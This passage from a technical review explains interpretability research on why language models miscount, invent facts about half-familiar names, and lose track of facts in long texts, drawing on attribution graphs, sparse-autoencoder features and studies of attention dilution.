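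4. The two final vectors are therefore almost equal after the first layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, so they can be made as close as one likes by lengthening the sequence.

Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model must give both sequences the same answer, and at least one answer must be wrong. Changing the output matrix could not help, because nothing would be left to tell the sequences apart.

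The proof depends on its assumption about position. Barbero and colleagues show that the attention weights needn't become alike when the scores alternate between high and low in opposite orders, so a position encoding that produced such scores might avoid the collapse. The proof also applies to sequences that end with the repeated token, but many counting prompts have an instruction after the list.

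The researchers measured the distance between Gemma-7B's final vectors for runs of ones that differed in length by one digit. The distance approached the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit, the remedy the theory suggests, kept the vectors apart.

Over-squashing, the term in the paper's title, is a related but separate result. Information from a token can reach the final vector by many routes, moving to a later position at some layers and staying in place at others. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a token can affect the final vector by multiplying the attention weights along each route and adding the products. Early tokens have many routes, while the last token has only one, which stays in place at every layer. This fits their finding that Gemini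 1.5 was better at copying a 0 from the start of a long run of ones than from the end, where it began to fail at about 300 digits. The upper limit doesn't by itself predict which wrong count a model will give.

Representational collapse plausibly explains errors on long runs of identical tokens. When asked to count long runs of ones, Gemini 1.5 often answered 100, which looks like a rough estimate of a number it could no longer represent exactly. Collapse is less likely to explain why commas helped Llama-3.2-3B count apples, because a list of ten is far shorter than the runs that merged in Gemma-7B. If the final vectors for 9, 10 and 11 apples had merged in Llama, Venkatesh's probes couldn't have distinguished them, whether they were reading count or length.

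Collapse also doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-1B could count ten repeated ones but not ten apples, since the argument applies equally to all repeated tokens. It explains even less about lists of different words, where Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B was much better at counting 12 items than 11. For short lists like these, the errors must come from how the model turns the information it still has into a number.

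## Invented answers about half-familiar names

A model can decline to answer a question about a person, whereas it must give some number when asked to count a list. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since superseded, declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays or to name a paper by Josh Batson, a little-known researcher. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a famous researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write.

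Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, propose that Haiku declines to answer by default and that recognising a name turns this default off. The model may then answer even when it doesn't know the particular fact.

### Features and attribution graphs

This explanation is about features rather than heads or neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector x from inside the model as a sum:

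x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises every active feature, so only a few of the many thousands are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Lindsey and colleagues used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a vector. Their transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Substituting it for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that is easier to follow than the original.

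Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an attribution graph of these features for a single prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention weights fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features, and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the logits.
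4. Discard the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.

The contribution of one feature to another is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The contributions sum to the later feature's total input, and the feature activates only if this total exceeds a threshold. The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing the same features there.

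### Declining by default

When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Naming a sport is a sensible way to continue the text, because such sentences nearly always end with one. Fine-tuning taught the model to avoid these guesses when it acts as an assistant.

The attribution graph suggests how the model avoids inventing answers. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. Unknown-name features, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names, activate this group further. The model therefore seems to treat a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise. Other features promote naming a sport, but for Batkin the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

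For Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". Several of the same suppressing features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. An example with invented figures shows why weak suppression can be enough. Here a "can't answer" feature needs a total input above 1 to become active:

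| Input to the "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Unknown name | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Known entity or known answer | 0 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Total | 6 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Resulting activation | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Once nothing promotes an apology, the model gives a plausible answer. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, and the paper it names is one of the best known in that field.

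### Turning refusal on and off

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by strengthening or weakening groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken known-answer features | Sometimes answers with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
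| Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | Doesn't decline |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen known-answer features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most important because the intervention corrected an error that the model had made on its own. Together with the Batson result, it is good evidence that these features can determine whether Haiku answers.

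However, the researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, which may put the network into states that no real prompt produces. The unknown-name features also did not make the model decline to answer the Jordan prompt, although the graph shows them promoting refusal. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their explanation of the error also rests on one invented paper, and they did not measure how often the circuit fails across many names.

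### Known and unknown names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each sparse-autoencoder feature on how well it separated the two groups:

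separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Features were ranked by their lowest score across the four categories, to find ones that work for names in general. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one was active on "Michael Jordan", and another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film title "20 Angry Men".

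The researchers then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature's direction to the residual stream made the model decline almost every time, and in one example made it decline a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's vector, so these tests also went far beyond normal activity.

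A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The model therefore seems to use this direction in normal operation. The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse, so fine-tuning probably used a signal that already existed. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

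Both studies found that recognising a name affects refusal, but they differed on which features had the most effect. In the small Gemma model, the unknown-name feature had a strong effect and the known-name feature a weak one. In Haiku, known-name features could prevent a refusal, but unknown-name features couldn't cause one for Jordan. The models, features and strengths all differed, so it's unclear whether the mechanisms also differ.

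### How recognition affects attention

Recognising a name may also affect which facts reach the answer. In Gemma 2, early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that two of the copying heads in the smaller model, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

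Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of a known name made these heads attend to the name less. Adding the known-name direction to an unknown name had the opposite effect. The researchers compared both with a random direction of the same size. Both changes were at the name itself, so they probably worked by altering the keys that the later heads match against.

This suggests another reason for the Karpathy error. If a familiar name attracts attention regardless of which facts the model has stored about it, the copying heads may pick up "deep learning" but none of his papers, giving later layers enough to make a plausible guess. Nobody has tested this in Haiku.

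### When a familiar name hides a missing fact

The circuit explains why Haiku answers the Karpathy question, but it is less good at explaining why the known-answer features are active when the answer is missing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on the different reasons models decline, describes such errors as misfires of the suppression. But Karpathy's name is familiar to Haiku, so the known-entity features may be working as usual. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model guesses from the name what it is likely to know.

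Ferrando and colleagues' main experiment can't test this because it left out names for which the model got exactly one fact right. Those are the half-familiar names on which recognition and knowledge are most likely to differ.

They also looked for signs of uncertainty in a Gemma chat model. Among questions the model answered, they found a feature that was more active before a random wrong answer than before a random right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In other texts, the feature responded to undisclosed or unknown information. So even when the model answered, its activations contained some information about whether the answer would be wrong.

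In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested Gemma-4-12B on Polish people and places and found a larger gap between familiarity and knowledge. A probe could tell real names from invented ones fairly well, but its score hardly rose with a name's popularity (a correlation of 0.09). If the model relies on a similar signal, an obscure writer will seem about as familiar to it as a famous one. The model mostly answered rather than declined on 149 names, but it was usually right about only 13 of them.

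Brzezinka changed the signal by taking the average difference between the model's vectors for known and unfamiliar athletes and adding or subtracting it at one layer. Refusals rose from 24% to 100% for well-known athletes. For obscure and invented ones, they fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent but false biographies instead. Random vectors of the same size never caused a refusal and often made the text incoherent. The test used the same 126 athletes from whom the difference was calculated, so the effect may be smaller for other names.

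Whether a model declines to answer depends on more than familiarity. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. The largest models Brzezinka tested from three other families also had a familiarity signal that distinguished real names from invented ones, but none of them declined once in 1,600 answers.

Researchers could test what the known-answer features in Haiku track by asking different questions about the same name. If the features are equally active when the model has to name Karpathy's field and when it has to name one of his papers, they respond to the name. If they are less active for the paper, the model represents some of the gap in its knowledge, and the error occurs because even weak suppression is enough to prevent a refusal.

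Haiku may also have stored a correct answer and failed to retrieve it, as models do on two-step questions. Karpathy co-authored another well-known paper with "ImageNet" in its title, so the model may have confused the two papers.

### Signals to decline that come too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a different account of why models answer when they should decline. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text was missing. For each question, they measured a margin before the model wrote anything:

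margin = highest logit for starting an answer − highest logit for declining

The margin was at or above zero on 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models favoured answering those. According to the researchers, components in earlier layers increasingly tilt the model towards answering, and later components push it towards declining but are often too weak to reverse the tilt. Haiku seems to work the other way round. It refuses by default unless it recognises the name.

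Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the components that favour declining to answer. Strengthening them by a factor of up to 3 reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models wrongly answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the models also declined 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%. Even at a factor of 1,000, the models still gave many wrong answers.

In another of their results, removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed roles. The removal switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to declining. The selection method may explain this, because it selects components that favour answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. These components may therefore mainly help the model tell the two apart.

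The two accounts may not conflict, because they cover different failures. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as the request for a paper by Karpathy. The apparent delay may also come partly from direct logit attribution, which would make an early "can't answer" signal look late if it acted through later layers.

### What attribution graphs leave out

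Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The known-name circuit may therefore be easier to trace than most.

One reason for the failures is that the replacement model only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that, in a smaller 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token only half the time on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. The error terms correct such differences on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them. Features accounted for about 80% of the input to the important parts of the graph, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt through features alone.

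Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost everything the graph showed at those letters was an error term, and the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs also normally show only active features. This is a particular problem for invented answers because the important features may be inactive, as the "can't answer" features mostly are on the Karpathy prompt. Ameisen and colleagues knew to look for those features because they had compared the prompts about Batkin and Jordan. Without such a pair, they would have had to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

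A graph can also match the model's answer while showing different steps to reach it. When the researchers disturbed a feature, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer later, but their responses differed more over further layers. The interventions in Haiku are therefore better evidence for the known-name circuit than the connections in the graph.

### Explaining where a head attends

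The graphs keep attention weights fixed, so they don't show why a head reads from one token rather than another. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the name comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention heads read from that token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by splitting attention scores into features. A score depends on the product of a query and a key, and each of these is approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair:

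score ≈ sum over all pairs of (query feature × key feature × how well the head matches them)

There are also terms for constants and errors. For the second "Aunt", the largest terms showed heads attending both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to remove them in 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensated.

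Kamath and colleagues also used the method to examine how Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits and others when it doesn't, and they found no clear sign that the model first recalls the right colour. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A model that checks answers this way might accept a famous deep-learning paper as Karpathy's because the two fit together, but the study didn't cover invented papers.

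Their method still leaves part of attention unexplained. A token's attention weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and researchers have to inspect those scores by hand to find out why a head ignored the other tokens. Error terms can hide the source of a feature with this method too. Applying it to the Karpathy prompt could show whether known-name features in Haiku draw attention to a name, as they seem to in Gemma.

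Researchers who label those heads would need to check the labels on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a Haiku head that earlier work had described as measuring line width, and found that the head also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. A head that appears to copy facts about athletes may likewise do something else when the question is about a researcher's papers.

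## Finding a fact in a long text

A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the right one, and it tends to do so more often as the prompt gets longer. To answer correctly, the model has to find one relevant passage among thousands of tokens and copy from it. Most explanations of this failure concern how much attention that passage receives.

### The heads that copy from a text

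Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do this copying. They used a test called needle in a haystack, which hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. One hidden sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head copies a token if, as the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token in the hidden sentence. Its retrieval score is:

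score = number of hidden-sentence tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the hidden sentence

The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In four model families, only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling them retrieval heads. Mostly the same heads remained retrieval heads after a model was trained further on longer texts or on chat.

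Ablating the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's score on the test to below 50%. Ablating random heads did much less harm. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but recommended something else, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Retrieval heads are therefore necessary for finding the fact.

That doesn't establish that the heads cause an intact model's errors. Wu and colleagues found that when the model copied the wrong passage, the heads were attending to that passage. When it invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, which often receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere (an "attention sink"). These patterns fit the errors, but the researchers didn't test whether redirecting the heads' attention changed the answers. A low retrieval score on a failed run is even weaker evidence, because the score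 only counts tokens that the model writes correctly.

### Why the target's share of attention falls

A head converts its scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the target token has score s and the other tokens have scores s_j, its weight is:

weight = e^s / (e^s + sum of all e^(s_j))

Suppose the text has n tokens and the target's score exceeds each of the others by g. Dividing the top and bottom by e^s gives:

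weight = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

With g = 8, the weight is about 0.75 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.03 in a text of 100,000. The target still has the highest score, but nearly all of the head's output now comes from other tokens, an effect called attention dilution. To keep the weight at 0.75, the target's lead would have to grow by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

A passage that resembles the target takes much more attention away from it than neutral text does. If one token in that passage scores only 1 below the target, it adds e^(−1), or 0.37, to the denominator, while each neutral token adds 0.0003. In the text of 1,000 tokens, this lowers the target's weight from 0.75 to 0.59, about as much as adding 1,100 neutral tokens would. It may also reduce the margin more than those neutral tokens would. Their share of the attention is divided among unrelated content, while the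 similar token gets 22% of the attention, all of which can support one wrong answer.

Removing most of the rivals may not help much. With 100 close rivals, the target's weight is 0.03. Removing 90 raises it only to 0.20, and removing the last ten raises it to 0.75. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from questions about collections of documents, where removing 90% of the most distracting documents may recover only a fraction of the lost performance.

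### A proof that attention must disperse

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention must eventually spread out. Suppose all scores lie between two fixed limits, m and M, and the head divides them by a temperature θ above zero before applying the softmax. Then no token's weight can exceed:

(1/n) × e^((M − m)/θ)

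This limit approaches zero as n grows. It applies to transformers because their scores are always bounded. A model has a finite vocabulary, its attention layers only average vectors, and its other layers are continuous functions, so its internal vectors stay within a fixed range however long the text is. The proof doesn't cover heads that attend only to nearby tokens or only to the highest-scoring token.

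The theorem guarantees that dispersion happens, but not at the text lengths people use. When Gemma 2B processed a file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8. In that file, a head with the average gap can give one token at most about 7% of its attention. A head with a gap of 14.8 could give one token 72% even in a million-token text.

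Longer inputs also cause problems other than dispersion. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024, and its attention spread out. Lowering the temperature to sharpen the attention raised accuracy on the sets of 1,024 only to 57.7%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) suggests why sharpening helped so little. At zero temperature, a head attends only to the item with the highest score, so there is no dispersion. But in a set of thousands, neighbouring items are closer in value than any the network had to rank in training, and small errors in the scores can put the wrong one first.

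### Retrieval at a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues identify dilution as the main obstacle to retrieval at a million tokens. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on collections of 256 short documents to write the four-digit code of the document that answers a question. On web-search questions, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, 43.8% from 2,500 and 0.2% from 10,000 (about 950,000 tokens).

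The researchers then split the output of layer 19's attention heads into the part that came from the right document and the rest. The right document's share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, where nearly all of the output came from the wrong documents. The total output remained strong, shrinking by only about a third.

Having more documents explains less than half of this change. In the six heads that carried the retrieval signal, the attention weight on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, so its odds against all the other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, which alone would have left a weight of about 0.19. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's score fell relative to the others.

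The model's design suggests that the right document's score fell because the query changed. Documents can't attend to one another, so the right document's keys stay almost the same as the collection grows. But the query comes from earlier layers that attended to the whole collection, and dilution in those layers may have damaged it. Patching in the query from a run with 500 documents would test this, but Gollapudi and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

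The larger collections also contained many more rivals, meaning documents that resembled the right one. The researchers had picked about 24 rivals for each question, and the full collection included all of them. The collection of 500 consisted mostly of right answers to other questions and had only about one such rival for every four questions. Between the collection of 500 and the full collection, the number of close rivals per question therefore rose roughly a hundredfold, while the number of documents rose twentyfold.

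A conventional retriever built from the same base model helps separate the two effects. It compares each document with the question independently, so no softmax divides attention among the documents. On the web-search questions, it fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, which suggests that close rivals explain most of the drop there. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two documents, it fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, so harder documents alone can't explain why the attention-based model fell from 97.0% to 0.5%.

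Gemini 3 Flash, tested without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the web-search questions. This is close to the conventional retriever's result, so it isn't clear evidence of dilution in a larger model.

The best causal evidence comes from a repair that let the later layers attend only to the 256 documents with the highest scores at layer 16. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA and from 0.2% to 18.8% on web search. The wrong documents most similar to the right ones were probably still among the 256, so the benefit seems to come from removing thousands of less relevant documents. However, the repair also brings the number of documents the later layers process back to the number used in training, which may explain part of the gain.

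### Rival facts in texts of the same length

Liu (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the text's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral versions used random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing versions used similar sentences that gave codes for randomly chosen nouns, sometimes including the river.

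Liu tested whether five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters could find a river's code in a text. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–100% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral and 11–21% of the time when it included competing sentences. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97–100% accurate without such a contradiction and 25–52% accurate with at least one. Similar sentences about other nouns made little difference.

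Liu describes this as a failure of retrieval, but even a perfect reader would have to guess when a text gives the river two codes and no sign of which is right. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little harm at these lengths, but much weaker evidence that models overlook the right passage because others compete with it. Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of competing passages that don't contradict the right one in longer texts.

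Attention to the right sentence tracked the errors. In each model, Liu took the eight heads that attended most to this sentence when it stood alone. Among competing sentences, their attention to it fell from 51–77% to 17–31%. This attention explained 35–58% of the variation in the drop in the right code's probability, while text length explained 2–8%. But a contradiction attracts attention and supplies another answer, so attention and accuracy could fall together without one causing the other. In texts without contradictions, attention explained only 2–10% of the variation. Liu ran no interventions and calls the evidence predictive, not causal.

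Liu's results also weaken an earlier argument that length alone is harmful. Du and colleagues hid the added text from a model's attention but kept the gap in positions, and accuracy still fell. When Liu did this with neutral text in Qwen2.5-1.5B, hiding 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the text visible did not lower it. The unfamiliar gap is therefore a more likely cause of the drop than the length.

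Questions with a definite answer provide better evidence for competition. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on lists that repeatedly changed the value of each category, then asked for the latest value. Average accuracy fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. When they asked for the first value in the same long lists, accuracy was 25%, so length alone can't explain the failures. More than half of the wrong answers about the latest value were earlier values from the same category.

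Chattaraj and Raj didn't measure attention, but Guo and colleagues repaired about half of a similar failure by patching the keys of outdated values. Their result is direct evidence that competing values can cause an error through attention, although their prompts were much shorter than a million tokens.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The measurements by Gollapudi and colleagues and by Liu are compatible because they cover different text lengths. If the target's lead over neutral tokens is 11, the formula gives the target a weight of 0.65 at 32,000 tokens and 0.06 at a million. The same head could pass all of Liu's neutral tests and still fail at a million tokens.

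The broader conclusions do conflict, and neither has enough support. Liu concludes that length itself doesn't cause the failures on long contexts, but tested nothing beyond 32,000 tokens. Gollapudi and colleagues call dilution the primary cause at a million tokens, but the number of rivals in their collections grew even faster than the number of documents. Researchers could settle the question by comparing a million tokens of neutral documents with a million tokens that include a fixed number of rivals.

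### Giving the right passage more attention

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether increasing attention to relevant tokens corrects the answer. In their diagnostic task, a model reads a list of links between points and must follow a path by looking up one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. In most steps, its retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but the attention that link received dropped sharply.

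This suggests that the heads can still find the right link when their signal has become too weak. But the top 5% is a generous standard, because the right link in a list of 1,000 can rank behind 49 wrong ones and still meet it.

Their repair, DySCO, needs no training. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It averages the attention of a small set of retrieval heads (16 in Qwen3-8B) to estimate which earlier tokens are relevant now.
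2. It selects the tokens that together account for 95% or 97.5% of that attention, up to a maximum of 8,192.
3. It adds log β to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, where β is greater than 1, and runs the model again.

Adding log β to a selected token's score multiplies its odds against each unselected token by β. In the formula, this has the same effect as making the neutral text β times shorter. It gives the target no advantage over a rival that is also selected, because both scores rise by the same amount.

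The researchers compared DySCO with a simpler method that sharpens all attention scores equally. The table shows how often each model found the whole path:

| Model and text length | Original | All scores sharpened | DySCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4,000 tokens | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16,000 tokens | 19% | 25% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, 16,000 tokens | 32% | 40% | 46% |
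| Qwen3-32B, 32,000 tokens | 21% | 19% | 33% |

When random heads selected the tokens, Qwen3-8B scored only 20% at 16,000 tokens. The gain therefore depends on heads that can find the relevant link, which makes this better causal evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy. On LongBench v2, a set of realistic questions about long documents, DySCO raised accuracy from 43.4% to 51.2% at 64,000 tokens. With random heads, it reached 47.0%, so nearly half of that gain didn't require retrieval heads.

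Weak attention still can't explain all the errors. DySCO left most of the long paths wrong and barely helped Qwen3-8B at 32,000 tokens. A path takes several correct steps, so a small improvement at each step might not show in this score. The retrieval heads may also have selected too many wrong links along with the right one. Strengthening a useful signal can also compensate for a fault elsewhere, as with the boosted bracket heads.

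Other interventions show that a drop in average attention is not enough to diagnose an error. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in small models. This didn't improve GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and how quickly a model's attention faded with distance didn't predict how well it retrieved facts. They studied distances of at most 100 tokens and didn't increase attention to the facts themselves, so their results don't rule out dilution in long texts.

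*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) changed how much attention 30 trained models gave to distant tokens. Their loss on long texts moved in the predicted direction every time. But the interventions also changed other properties of attention, such as how evenly it was spread, so the work doesn't show that attention to distant tokens caused the changes in loss.

### Why facts in the middle are harder to find

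Dilution depends on how many tokens a text contains, so it doesn't explain why some models find a fact near the beginning or end more easily than one in the middle. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) propose that models learn this pattern from the kinds of recall that training rewards. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B from scratch on lists of 64 words.

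One task required the models to repeat the whole list in any order. They did this almost perfectly but usually began with the first words. Another task required only the last one to seven words, and training on it made the models favour the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end.

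The lists are too short for dilution over thousands of tokens to matter, and the models could recall the middle when trained only on the whole-list task. This is good evidence that training demands can produce the pattern. It doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces it in the same way, because the researchers chose the mixture of tasks.

The preference for the beginning also seems to depend on processing text in one direction. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, started its recall from the first word. T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, started from anywhere in the list. In a transformer that attends only backwards, early tokens have more routes to the final vector, as in the over-squashing analysis of counting.

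To test the role of attention sinks, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted whole attention layers in which heads focused strongly on the first token. On the whole-list task, recall fell most for the first word but also fell across the rest of the list. On the task that needed only the last few words, recall didn't change significantly. In GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the advantage for words at the start of the list disappeared.

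These layers therefore help cause the good recall at the beginning, but disrupting them didn't improve recall in the middle, so the experiment doesn't identify a component that makes recall fail there. Ye and colleagues describe the effect as less pronounced in recent models, and in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments it was weak or absent in Llama, the largest model they trained.
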